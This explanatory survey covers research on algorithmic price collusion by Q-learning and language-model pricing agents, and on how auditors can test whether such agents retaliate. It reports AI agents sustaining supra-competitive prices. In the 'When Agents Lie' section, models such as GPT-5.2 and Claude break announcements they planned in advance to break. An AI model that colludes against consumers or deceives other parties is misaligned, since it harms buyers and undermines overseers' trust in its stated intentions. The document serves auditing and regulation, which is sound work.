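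To compare random exploration with optimistic initialization, Calvano and colleagues used a market where all customers buy from the cheaper seller, each unit costs 1 to make and nobody pays more than 2. Agents without memory should charge just above cost. With random exploration, they almost always settled on about 1.07, the lowest price on the grid above cost, but with optimistic initialization they settled on much higher prices. Agents with one round of memory but almost no concern for the future showed the same difference. As the discount factor δ rose, randomly exploring agents raised their prices until they earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profits.

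The best evidence for genuine collusion is that randomly exploring agents reach high prices only when they remember past prices and care about later profits. If high prices came only from poor learning, they should also appear when agents lack either trait and punishment cannot work. Forced price cuts gave matching results. Randomly exploring agents punished the deviations, while optimistically initialized agents that had no memory or hardly valued the future did not.

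The 2020 article reported that agents with high initial estimates and no random exploration "learn to collude almost perfectly". Those agents had memory and a δ of 0.95, so they could have learned to punish. But their profits alone can't show that they did, because the same method produces high prices without any punishment in other settings.

In a conference abstract, Lambin argues more broadly that the agents do not genuinely collude, that simultaneous learning causes the high prices, and that the apparent punishments are spurious. The 2023 article describes a possible mechanism from work by Banchio and Mantegazza. In a prisoner's dilemma without memory, two agents that rarely explore can keep switching between cooperation and defection, because each updates only its value estimate for the action it just took, and the estimate for defection changes faster. With more exploration, they learn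 to defect.

Even if Lambin is right about how the high prices arise, a price cut may still be unprofitable once training is over.

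## A state-by-state check of the same pricing agents

After training, an auditor can calculate exactly whether deviating is profitable, because each pricing agent's strategy is a table with 225 entries. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this for the 1,024 pairs of agents on which they repeated the forced price cut. They trained each pair for two million rounds in the market of the 2020 experiment, then switched off learning and exploration.

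On average, the forced agent gained 0.035 in discounted profit in the round of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards. The net loss of 0.173 is a little over half of one round's profit. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 percent. In the other 78, the rival responded, but too mildly to cancel the gain.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated each agent's best plan against its partner's frozen table. This plan raised the agent's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, with a median of 16.2 percent and a maximum of 93.7 percent. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents did so in only one pair. The other 1,023 pairs were therefore not in Nash equilibrium, although most had passed the forced-cut test.

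Unlike the original, their training stopped after a fixed number of rounds and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 rounds. To see whether these differences explained the result, they trained five more pairs of agents without restarts until the strategies stopped changing. The forced price cut was unprofitable in all five, and the best plan still gained 10.4 percent on average.

### Finding the best plan

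Suppose agent 1's owner wants the best plan against agent 2. Agent 2's next price, r(s), depends only on the state s, which consists of both agents' prices in the last round. If agent 1 charges p, it earns the profit from p against r(s), and the next state is (p, r(s)). The owner therefore faces an ordinary decision problem with 225 states, 15 possible prices in each and no randomness. The highest discounted profit available from state s satisfies

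V*(s) = the maximum over p of [profit from p against r(s) + δV*(p, r(s))].

One way to solve this is to repeat the one-shot deviation test. The owner starts with agent 1's own table, calculates the value of each state, and tests the 14 other prices in every state. Wherever another price does better, the owner enters the best one in the table, then recalculates the values and tests again. By the policy improvement theorem, these changes never make the agent worse off from any state. The number of possible tables is finite, so the procedure ends with a table that passes every test, and that table is a best response.

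A plan with a longer memory could not earn more, because agent 2 reacts only to the last prices. The right-hand side of the equation depends on the state s only through r(s), the price agent 2 is about to charge, so the owner can follow the best plan knowing only that price.

In the market with two prices, den Boer and colleagues could examine all 256 pairs of strategies. With 15 prices, a single agent has 15²²⁵ possible strategies, a number with 265 digits. Nobody can list them all, but checking a given pair state by state is easy.

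### Why the forced cut missed the gain

The two results seem to contradict the one-shot deviation principle. The principle applies here because there are finitely many states, both agents observe them, profits are bounded and δ is 0.95. If an agent can gain from a longer plan, it must also be able to gain from some one-shot deviation.

It need not be the deviation that the experimenters forced. A full test covers 225 states, 14 alternative prices in each state, and two agents, which makes

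225 × 14 × 2 = 6,300 comparisons.

If a pair has settled on constant prices, forcing one price cut on each agent covers two of these comparisons, and trying every alternative at the settled prices covers 28. The remaining 6,272 concern states that do not arise in normal play, so they are not covered by a test that starts from the settled prices and then returns control to the agents.

The forced-cut test can miss a gain, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose both agents charge 1.78 and earn about 0.323 per round. If agent 1 cuts its price to 1.58 and then goes back to its own table, agent 2 responds to the cut with 1.54, and agent 1 loses more than it gained. But agent 2's table has two flaws. If agent 1 charges 1.62 during the price war, agent 2 jumps to 1.93. And if the last prices were 1.66 for agent 1 and 1.93 for agent 2, agent 2 charges 1.93 again.

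Agent 1's owner can then charge 1.58 for one round, 1.62 for the next, and 1.66 in every later round. The demand formula gives earnings of 0.355 in the first of these rounds, 0.239 in the second, and 0.413 in each round after that. The discounted average is about 0.402 per round, 25 percent more than the agent earns at the settled prices.

A one-shot test can find the flaw in the state where the last prices were 1.66 and 1.93. Suppose agent 1's own table is worth an average of 0.32 from there. Charging 1.66 once more and then returning to the table gains

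0.05 × (0.413 − 0.32) ≈ 0.005.

The forced cut never leads to this state, so its result is unaffected.

The real pairs probably have flaws of this kind. Undercutting the usual price in every round without provoking any response would raise a profit of about 0.32 by roughly 0.035, or 11 percent. The best plans gain more than that on average, so at least some of them must get the rival to charge more than its usual price.

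Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trace the flaws to how the agents learn. As exploration fades, the agents visit fewer and fewer states. Their value estimates for the other states stay at their initial settings or are based on only a handful of visits, and nothing corrects them after training. They suggest that the pairs may be in something like a self-confirming equilibrium, where the agents' estimates are correct on the path of play but wrong off it.

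An experiment by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso with finer price grids supports this explanation. Their collusion index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. With the same amount of training, the index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. An agent with 200 prices has a table of eight million value estimates, so two million rounds can update at most a quarter of them.

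### How small losses add up

The approximate version of the principle gives a minimum size for the hidden one-shot gains. At δ = 0.95, a plan can gain up to 1/(1−0.95) = 20 times as much as the best one-shot deviation. If one-shot deviations gain up to 0.5 percent of discounted profit, a plan can gain up to 10 percent. A plan can gain 17.5 percent only if a one-shot deviation gains at least 0.875 percent in some state. For a plan that gains 10.4 percent, the minimum is 0.52 percent.

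The factor of 20 cancels if the auditor instead measures one-shot gains as a share of one round's profit. If no one-shot deviation gains more than 5 percent of one round's normal profit, no plan can raise the discounted total by more than 5 percent.

In the 2020 experiment, the average Q-loss was 0.2 percent on path and 1.8 percent over all states. Whether these figures agree with the newer result depends on how Calvano and colleagues calculated them.

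The figures are compatible if the agent goes back to its own table after the deviation, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso assume. By the performance difference lemma, if a plan earns 17.5 percent more, the one-shot gains in the states it visits must average 0.875 percent, with later rounds weighted less. This is far above the on-path average of 0.2 percent but below the 1.8 percent average over all states, so a plan that leaves the path could achieve gains of the required size.

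If the calculation instead assumes that the agent sets the best prices in all later rounds, the best plan's total gain is the discounted sum of the Q-losses along the agent's own path. An average loss of 0.2 percent adds up to about 4 percent, and the plan would gain nothing in the half of sessions classified as Nash equilibria. These results are hard to reconcile with the newer experiment, in which only one pair in 1,024 was an equilibrium. Different training might explain part of the gap, but there was still 10.4 percent to gain in the five pairs trained under the original stopping rule.

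The question remains open because the 2020 article's description is ambiguous and five pairs are too few to show what the original training usually produces. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have published their trained tables, so other researchers could calculate both versions of Q-loss for the same agents and see which is closer to 0.2 percent.

### Is the rival's response a punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso go further and argue that the agents have no punishment mechanism, meaning a rule that responds to departures from a prescribed path and makes them unprofitable. In several tests, they examine what the agents' responses consist of.

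One test is whether prices return to their high level after a disturbance. When both tables are frozen, each state leads to exactly one next state, so prices must eventually settle on a constant pair of prices or a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of tables, all 225 states lead to the same constant pair or cycle, so prices return to their old level after any disturbance. For comparison, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test on 1,024 pairs of tables with random values.

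| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of resting points or cycles | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Average share of states that lead to the main one | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Exact return after a forced deviation | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average rounds until the return | 5.1 | 14.1 |

Even random tables usually return, so the return alone is weak evidence of punishment. Trained agents return faster and more reliably, and more often to a high price. But a single resting point is not evidence against punishment either. Two agents that play win-stay lose-shift also return to cooperation from every state, and that strategy is an equilibrium in den Boer and colleagues' two-price market.

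Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether the agents' tables are too simple to hold a punishment rule. They wrote two such rules by hand in tables of the same size. Under the reactive rule, an agent charges the competitive price if its rival's last price was below a threshold, and the cooperative price otherwise. Under the grim rule, it also charges the competitive price if its own last price was competitive, so its own price records that punishment has begun. When a scripted rival undercut for five rounds, the reactive agent punished it for five rounds and the grim agent never stopped.

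The tables can therefore hold clear punishment rules, but the agents did not learn any. A hand-written rule is still not necessarily an equilibrium. Two copies of the reactive rule would play like two tit-for-tat agents, and in the two-price market they would fail the one-shot deviation test for the same reason. An agent due to retaliate would earn about 0.246 per round from the alternation that followed, but it would earn 0.338 by forgiving and restoring mutual high prices.

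The trained agents also played against a scripted grim-trigger opponent, starting from a round in which both sides had charged the cooperative price. Within four rounds, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents undercut the opponent and set off permanent punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent. But a frozen agent that sees only the last prices cannot distinguish grim trigger from any other opponent that has charged the same prices so far. The test supports the narrower conclusion that most agents do not keep cooperating when a new opponent offers to.

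Finally, they compared each agent's responses to its rival's last price with the prices that would earn the most in a single round. The correlation averaged only 0.18, with individual values from −0.70 to 0.84. This is weak evidence about punishment, because an agent punishing its rival may charge less than the price that earns the most that round.

The best-response calculation is the strongest part of the case. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that the rival's price cut, whatever its purpose, makes a single undercut unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. But the best longer plan is still profitable in nearly all of them. They conclude that high prices last because neither agent ever tries the profitable deviations.

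### Swapping partners

The best-response calculation holds each agent's training partner fixed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired agents from different training runs, again with learning off. Across 2,000 random pairings, the average collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4 percent of the new pairs priced below the competitive level. The index was still only 0.138 when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so a mismatch between the old prices does not explain the drop.

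According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Eschenbaum and colleagues had already swapped partners in 2022, in a version of the market with 20 prices. Their agents also fell back to competitive prices on average. Eschenbaum and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning that each agent had adapted too closely to its training partner. When they let each agent see only its own last price, prices stayed high after the swap. Such agents cannot respond to a rival's price cut, so retaliation by the rival cannot be keeping their prices high.

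Calvano and colleagues had swapped the agents' partners while the agents kept learning. The profit measure fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, and further learning reversed part of the drop. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso infer that a competition authority could break up coordination among frozen agents by changing who competes with whom, but that the effect might not last if the agents keep learning.

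Equilibrium is a property of a pair of agents, so a collapse after a swap does not prove that the original pair was out of equilibrium. Two grim-trigger agents that expect different prices would punish each other forever, even if each had been in equilibrium with its old partner. Neither a pass nor a failure carries over to a new pairing, so an auditor has to repeat the 6,300 comparisons for each one.

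### Training agents not to retaliate

If retaliation keeps prices high, a designer could try to remove it during training. Sivachandran and Paleja propose a method for this, called CURB, in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*. CURB reduces an agent's reward when the agent's prices depend on whether its rival has just deviated.

They measure this dependence by total variation distance, which compares how likely the agent is to charge each price p after a deviation and after cooperation:

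TV = ½ × the sum over all p of |P(p after a deviation) − P(p after cooperation)|.

The distance is 0 if the agent behaves identically in both cases and 1 if the two cases have no prices in common. If an agent always charges 1.78 after cooperation, but after a deviation charges 1.78 with probability 0.4 and 1.54 with probability 0.6, its distance is 0.6. CURB estimates the distance from the last 500 rounds and counts a price below the rival's recent median as a deviation.

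Sivachandran and Paleja prove that if punishment in a two-player equilibrium lowers the deviator's discounted average payoff by D, and payoffs in one round span a range R, the distance must be at least D/R. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger lowers a defector's average from 3 to 1, so the minimum is 2/5 = 0.4. Grim trigger's actual distance is 1.

During training, each agent's reward is its profit minus a penalty of λ times its distance. The main theorem concerns agents that settle on one of Abreu's simple penal codes. If λ is large enough, the code must be what Sivachandran and Paleja call trivial, meaning that its intended path and all its punishment paths are the same.

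They conclude that nobody punishes under a trivial code, but this does not follow from the definition alone. Under such a code, a deviation restarts the path, and the restart can itself be a punishment. Suppose the path is two rounds of mutual defection followed by permanent cooperation. The code is trivial because all its paths coincide, yet at δ = 0.9 an agent that defects during the cooperative phase gets 2.858 instead of 3. The penalty would still reflect this response, so the problem is in the theorem's definition of a trivial code, not in the method.

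The theorem also requires a stronger penalty than any used in the experiments, so it does not cover them. Its threshold for λ is never below the payoff range R. Sivachandran and Paleja scale profits so that the monopoly profit equals 1. With that scaling, the demand formula gives an R of about 1 in the two-firm market, but they tested penalties only from 0.05 to 0.5.

Even without retaliation, two agents might each charge the monopoly price regardless of what the other does. They would fail a one-shot deviation test because either would gain by undercutting, but they might never discover this. Every 100 rounds of training, CURB therefore has each agent learn from five made-up rounds in which it undercuts and its rival does not respond.

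In the two-firm market of the 2020 experiment, profits without CURB ended up 88 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, averaged over 20 runs. With CURB at λ = 0.2, the figure was 0.3 percent. The penalty alone at that strength lowered profits only partway, and the invented experience alone had almost no effect. With three firms, λ had to be 0.5 to bring profits close to the competitive level. CURB also eliminated the extra profits in a market where firms choose quantities, and greatly reduced them among agents that use neural networks instead of tables.

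Sivachandran and Paleja used a forced price cut to check whether the penalty had removed retaliation. Without the penalty, the rival followed the cut and both prices then recovered. With the penalty alone at λ = 0.5, the rival did not react.

They explicitly assume that Q-learning agents with high prices have learned simple penal codes, and say that earlier experiments suggest this. The best-response results contradict the assumption. A simple penal code, as they define it, is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but all but one of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs failed even the weaker condition of Nash equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues also found subgame perfection only very rarely, so the theorem covers strategies that agents in this market seldom learn.

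CURB can still work without that assumption because it penalizes any reaction to a rival's deviation, whether or not the reaction is part of an equilibrium. High prices that don't depend on such reactions are harder to address. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues show that two pricing algorithms can form a Nash equilibrium with near-monopoly prices even though neither explicitly encodes a threat. Sivachandran and Paleja leave open whether their measure would detect collusion that works without punishment. An agent that sees only its own last price would incur almost no penalty, so any improvement would have to come from the invented experience. Sivachandran and Paleja tested that component by itself only on agents that could see and punish their rivals.

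## Language-model agents after a forced deviation

An auditor has to force deviations to learn a language model's strategy, because it can't be read from a table the way a Q-learning agent's can. Tran and Yu did this with language-model agents in two repeated games.

One game is the pricing game from the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues. The other is a trading game based on the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model. In each round, two traders privately learn what an asset is worth and order some of it, while other participants place random orders. A market maker sees only the total and sets a price that rises with it, so a large order by one trader worsens the price for both. In the standard version, each trader orders 0.71 per unit of the asset's value in the one-round equilibrium. Two traders acting as a cartel would order 0.53 each and earn an eighth more. A trader cheats on the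 cartel by ordering more, and the other can punish it by doing the same.

Thirteen language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, played from a prompt alone. Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small models, with up to 4 billion parameters, against either copies of themselves or scripted opponents.

### Two copies of one market

To test a forced deviation, the experimenters copy a running market, including both agents' records and notes. The forced agent regains control after one round, unlike in Yao and colleagues' experiment. In the pricing game, the forced agent either cuts its price by 10 percent or charges the price that earns the most in that round.

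Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies could answer differently even without a deviation. Tran and Yu therefore give both copies the same random draws. In trial runs without a deviation, the copies gave the same answers 94 to 98 percent of the time on Tran and Yu's own servers, but only 23 to 45 percent of the time through OpenAI's service. The lower agreement makes the OpenAI results noisier but does not bias them.

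If both agents charge 1.81 and the forced agent cuts to 1.63, a rival that also charges 1.63 in the next round has matched the full cut, which is a response of 1 per unit. A smaller response is not necessarily a punishment, because even a seller that cares only about its current profit should lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of a rival's cut, depending on the prices. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement only if it exceeds this baseline and the deviation is unprofitable. In the trading game, the baseline is zero.

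The one-shot deviation test checks whether the deviation is profitable. Tran and Yu measure the forced agent's gain at δ = 0.95 over the round of the deviation and the next four to eight rounds.

| Pricing agent | Rival's response per unit of the cut | Does the most profitable one-round cut pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, told to punish | 1.72 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.09 | Yes |
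| gpt-oss-20b, prompted | 0.23 | Unclear |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 1.01 | Unclear |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against itself | 0.00 | Unclear |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against tit for tat | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a cheater | 1.00 | No |

The Q-learning and Qwen3-8B agents responded to the most profitable cut, and the others responded to a 10 percent cut. The three trained agents come from one training run each.

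The test detects punishment by the agents in the first two rows, which are known to punish. Among the prompted models, only GPT-5.2 clearly retaliated. It matched the cut, while a seller maximising current profit would have followed it by 0.37. Yet GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. The forced agent's gains also varied too much to show whether cutting the price against GPT-5.2 is profitable, so the evidence that it retaliates is stronger than the evidence that its retaliation deters price cuts.

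Several other prompted models charged high prices for reasons unrelated to their rival. Multiplying every price and cost by ten changes only the currency unit, so equilibrium prices should keep the same position relative to the competitive and monopoly prices. In six of seven cases under Tran and Yu's prompt, the agents' prices changed position after this rescaling, which suggests that the agents were following a fixed rule about numbers.

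Language-model traders didn't retaliate unless told to. Of 140 tests on uninstructed traders, two showed a response significantly above zero, about as many as chance would produce. Traders told to punish did so when they could see each other's orders. When they saw only the total, random orders set off false alarms, and their response to a real deviation was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### Why matching a price cut deters so little

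The two Qwen3-0.6B pairs trained against scripted opponents earn the same profits, but only one can be exploited by a 10 percent price cut. Agents in both pairs charge 2.00, twice their cost, and each earns 0.333 per round. Under the demand formula, an agent forced to cut its price to 1.80 earns 0.421 in that round. The rival trained against tit for tat does not react, so the forced agent keeps the gain of 0.088, or 39 percent of a round's competitive profit. Tran and Yu measured the same figure.

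In the next round, the rival trained against a cheater charges 1.80 while the forced agent returns to 2.00. The forced agent earns only 0.237, which cancels its gain from deviating. If both then stay at 1.80, each earns 0.327 per round, slightly less than before. Over nine rounds, the forced agent's measured loss is 18 percent of one round's competitive profit.

Small price cuts are profitable even when the rival follows them. The pair's price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price of about 1.93, so both agents earn more when one cuts to 1.90 and the other follows. Tran and Yu found that cuts of up to 5 percent raise the deviating agent's profit and cuts of 20 percent reduce it, and concluded that the pair is not in equilibrium.

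Seven of the nine training runs against the cheater produced pairs that kept prices high. In three of those, a forced 10 percent price cut was profitable over the nine rounds Tran and Yu counted, because the agents only passed the low price back and forth. Whether this pattern deters price cuts depends on how many rounds the auditor counts. If it repeats exactly, the forced agent is down 6 percent of one round's competitive profit after eight rounds, up 20 percent after nine, and down 18 percent in total if the pattern never ends. An auditor can avoid this problem by following play until it settles or by calculating limits on how much the remaining rounds could add.

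The starting point also matters. When the experimenters first held both agents at 2.00 for eight rounds, a 10 percent cut was profitable in nearly every tested Qwen3 pair that had trained against the cheater without further help.

The model could deter the cheating opponent with a price war, a costly cut to well below the opponent's price, after which the opponent stopped cheating for ten rounds. Answering each cheat this way would have earned the model about 5 percent more than the best alternatives, but no language model learned to do so unaided. In each of the nine runs, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers to a cheat, too rarely to learn that it was profitable.

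Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's answers with a price war during training and rewarded the model as if it had chosen the price war itself. The model now learned to wage price wars in all four runs, but in three of them its copies later did so only in situations like those where training had forced one. An agent's retaliation after one history is therefore weak evidence that it would retaliate after another.

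### What prices and written plans can show

Earlier evidence about retaliation by language models came mostly from the prices they set and the plans they wrote. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in the same market for 300 rounds. They ran this 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts included an instruction to maximize long-run profit. One repeated that profit came first, and the other added that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales volume. Both led to prices above the competitive level, and the profit-focused prompt produced near-monopoly profits.

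Fish and colleagues tested for punishment by regressing each agent's price on both agents' prices in the previous round. When the rival's previous price was lower by 1, an agent's price was lower by 0.10 under the profit-focused prompt and by 0.02 under the other prompt. They describe this as consistent with rewards and punishments, but a seller that only maximised its current profit would also follow its rival's price. Tran and Yu found a coefficient of 0.21, about twice the 0.10 above, for a gpt-oss-20b agent told to care only about the current round. The method also cannot measure how agents respond to price changes when prices hardly move, as in the two pairs that charge 2.00.

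The agents' written plans provide better evidence, but of how the content of a plan affects prices. Among 88,419 sentences from these plans, Fish and colleagues found 239 that mention a price war, nearly all of them closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then reset the games to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with one of three such sentences, and let the agent set its price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount. They also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that alone can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

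The written plan thus influences the agent's next price. However, an agent may expect a price war that its rival would not start, so two agents could both keep prices high to avoid retaliation that neither would carry out.

Tran and Yu compared what models wrote with what they did. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses and did retaliate, while open models mentioned them in up to 16 percent of responses and did not retaliate. Asking a model outright how it would behave is no more reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no, although GPT-4 agents had set prices near the monopoly level in their experiment.

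In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the two-prompt experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. Prices ended up above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the profit-focused prompt and 29 percent with the other. Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices only partway to the competitive level. Charging the agents the damages they could expect to pay for high prices brought prices close to that level, and adding another participant to the market lowered prices further.

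These results cover only prices, which may be enough for a regulator, but they don't show whether the remedies stopped agents from retaliating or only changed a pricing rule that had always ignored the rival. Garra observes that the two sellers' average prices tend to be high or low together and suggests that they track each other. A simpler explanation is that both agents could be anchoring on the currency unit, which varies between runs but is the same for both agents within a run. Many of Tran and Yu's prompted agents anchored on the unit, and this would make the two sellers' prices similar even if neither reacted to the other. Forcing one agent to cut its price would distinguish between these explanations.

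### Plans made one round ahead

An auditor might use an agent's written plans to predict what it will do, even if those plans reveal little about a rival. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in six games with groups of five agents. In each of ten rounds, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others without being bound by it, and then acted.

The models often broke their announcements, at rates that varied by game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent of its announcements in a game about splitting a restaurant bill and 15.3 percent in one where the lowest effort determined everyone's reward. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0 to 61.9 percent across the six games, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2 to 98.6 percent.

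Private plans predicted agents' actions better in the games with the most broken announcements. In those games, agents had planned over 90 percent of their breaches, writing beforehand that they would announce one action and take the other. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everybody loses unless somebody makes a sacrifice, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5 percent of its breaches. In 27.9 percent of all its decisions, it planned and announced one action and then took the other, so its private plan was wrong at least that often.

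Shi and colleagues caution that the plans are text the model generates and may not reflect what determines its actions. A deviation test also needs to show what an agent would do after a surprise, but a plan for the coming round usually concerns a situation the agent expects. The private plans did include a planned reaction to the others' announcements, but the reported rates compare only the planned action, the announcement and the final action.

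Behavior also changed within the ten rounds. In the restaurant game, Claude broke all its announcements in the first round and 6 percent in the second, after it had seen the results, so a test of the first round alone would have been very misleading.

### A proof about the path that play takes

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves a result about agents that form beliefs about each other's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and eventually play close to a best response to those beliefs. The result may sound like a claim that reasoning agents always end up in equilibrium, in which case auditors would need fewer tests.

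The proof assumes that every agent gives positive probability to anything that can actually happen. A theorem by Blackwell and Dubins then implies that the agents' predictions become accurate along the path of play. Since each agent also comes close to a best response to its predictions, its behavior on that path eventually makes sense given what actually happens there. For every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a round after which play stays within ε of the play produced by an ε-Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. Kang excludes a class of games in which this last step fails.

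Here "within ε" compares only what the two sets of strategies make likely to happen. If μ and ν are the probabilities they give to future courses of play, the distance between them is

d(μ, ν) = ½D₁ + ¼D₂ + ⅛D₃ + …,

where Dₜ is the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν give to any event in the next t rounds. Histories that both sets of strategies rule out do not affect this distance, however differently the agents would behave after them.

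Suppose the two unconditional cooperators each share their owner's mistaken belief that the other plays grim trigger. Both correctly predict cooperation in every round, and they play exactly as two real grim-trigger agents would, which are in Nash equilibrium at δ = 0.75. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds from the first round, even though either agent could gain by defecting forever, because the other would keep cooperating.

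Forcing one agent to defect would reveal this at once, because the other would keep cooperating. The theorem doesn't cover that history, which has probability zero in ordinary play. Kang states that agents can keep wrong beliefs about histories that play never reaches. The theorem also doesn't guarantee subgame perfection or limit how long the agents need to reach equilibrium.

A corollary for one decision rule also requires every strategy an agent considers possible, including the other agents' real ones, to give each action at least some small probability after every history. An agent that plays its best response would not normally do this, so a designer would have to add random actions. Play would then sometimes reach histories that begin with an accidental deviation, and the guarantee would cover those that occur late enough. These histories could still be very rare. An agent that made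 a particular mistake once in a thousand rounds would make it twice in a row only about once in a million.

### What a complete test would cost

Since neither plans nor proofs settle what happens off path, the auditor has to test it. Suppose two language-model agents play the pricing game with 15 prices and see only the last round's prices. The auditor wants to know what each of the 15 prices is worth to each agent in each state, which makes

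225 × 15 × 2 = 6,750 values.

To estimate one value, the auditor starts a game in the chosen state, forces the chosen price for one round, returns control and records the discounted average profit. The agents act partly at random, so the auditor has to repeat this many times and take the mean. If profits range from 0 to 1 per round and δ is 0.95, each run can stop after 90 rounds, because later rounds can change the discounted average by at most 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.01.

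Hoeffding's inequality limits the risk that such a mean is far off. If n independent results all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their mean misses the true value by ε or more is at most

2e^(−2nε²).

The probability that at least one of the 6,750 estimates is off by that much is at most 6,750 times as large. For joint confidence of 95 percent, the auditor sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for n. With ε = 0.05,

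n = ln(2 × 6,750/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 12.51/0.005 ≈ 2,500 runs.

The test takes about 1.5 billion rounds (6,750 values × 2,500 runs per value × 90 rounds per run) and twice as many answers from the models. Stopping each run after 90 rounds can add a further 0.01 to the error. Keeping the total error below 0.05 would take about 3,900 runs per value, or 2.4 billion rounds in total.

Tran and Yu report that a model with 8 billion parameters can play 40 games of 200 rounds, plus deviation tests of roughly the same size, in about one hour on a single graphics processor. At that speed, 1.5 billion rounds would take about eleven years. Many processors could share the work, but larger models that reason at length before each answer would need far more computation.

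An error of 0.05 is also too large to rule out profitable plans. At δ = 0.95, a longer plan can gain 20 times as much as the best one-shot deviation. To show that no plan gains more than 0.05, the auditor must show that no one-shot deviation gains more than 0.0025. Each gain is the difference between two values, so even if all the true gains are zero, both must be estimated to within 0.00125. Reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.00125, a factor of 40, requires 1,600 times as many runs, or more than two trillion rounds in total.

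Hoeffding's inequality holds even when results vary as much as their range allows, so the test can need far fewer rounds in practice. If the agents do not randomise, one run per value is enough, and the test takes about 600,000 rounds. Giving both copies of a market the same random draws also reduces the number of runs needed, because much of the chance variation then cancels out of the difference. If the auditor knows that the agents react only to the previous round's prices, it can estimate the probability of each price in each of the 225 states and then solve for the values.

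That last condition rarely holds for language models. Fish and colleagues showed their agents the last 100 rounds, and even 30 rounds of this game can produce more than 10⁷⁰ different histories.

### Which histories to test

The simplest choice is to draw histories at random. If 300 drawn histories all pass, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of histories fail, with each history weighted by its probability of being drawn. But an owner may be able to exploit a single failure. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a uniform sample of 300 has less than a 0.1 percent chance of including the one history at which grim trigger fails, even though two grim-trigger agents reach that history in every game.

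Random histories are more useful if they resemble what could happen in practice. The auditor can generate them by letting the agents play normally and overriding one agent in a few randomly chosen rounds, rather than making up whole histories. This focuses the tests on histories that an owner's interventions could produce.

An auditor can also design test histories around known weaknesses. For an agent that seems to punish, these can test the first round of a punishment, the round in which it should end, and a second deviation during it. The auditor should vary the size of the deviation and the length of settled play before it, since both changed the verdict on Tran and Yu's agents. The tests should also cover both agents, price rises, and the last round if the game has one. Designed tests take little compute and are easy to interpret, but they find only faults that someone has thought of.

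A third approach is to search for a profitable plan by freezing one agent and training an opponent to earn as much as possible against it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate the best plan exactly for Q-learning agents. For a language model, the auditor can only search, but any plan that reliably earns more than the intended strategy is proof of a failure. The auditor can then undo the plan's departures from that strategy one at a time, starting with the last, to find a history where a one-shot deviation is profitable.

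If the search finds nothing, the agent may still be exploitable, especially if the opponent explored few actions. Tran and Yu's language models missed a profitable price war because they hardly ever tried one. Q-learning agents that tried every price found it in 49 of 50 runs, though they also had about 30 times as much experience. An auditor who uses a language model as the opponent should force it to try unusual actions during training.

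Searching also favours plans that did well by luck, so the auditor should run the best plan again with new random draws before reporting a gain. With a limited budget, it makes sense to start with designed histories, use their results to guide the search, and set aside some random histories to estimate how common failures are.

### Records the agent would never have produced

Writing a game history into a prompt takes much less work than playing the game to that point, but the history may include actions the agent would be unlikely to take. Suppose an agent always cooperates unless its partner defects, and the auditor gives it a record in which it defected without provocation in round 3. The agent may conclude that it is supposed to defect, or that the record belongs to another player. The auditor then learns from its next action how it responds to a confusing record.

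Subgame perfection does require a test at such histories, and they can occur in practice, since an owner who overrides an agent for one round leaves this kind of record. But everything else the agent sees should also match what it would see after a real override. In Tran and Yu's test, the experimenters replace only the forced agent's action, and the agent still writes its own note for the next round. The note might give a price of 1.81 while the record shows 1.63. The test is realistic if an owner's override would leave the same mismatch, but if the owner would also correct the note, the auditor should correct it too.

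The problem is smaller for the rival, which has acted normally throughout. The only unexpected move in its record is its partner's. An auditor who mainly wants to know whether an agent punishes can therefore rely on histories in which only the partner has deviated.

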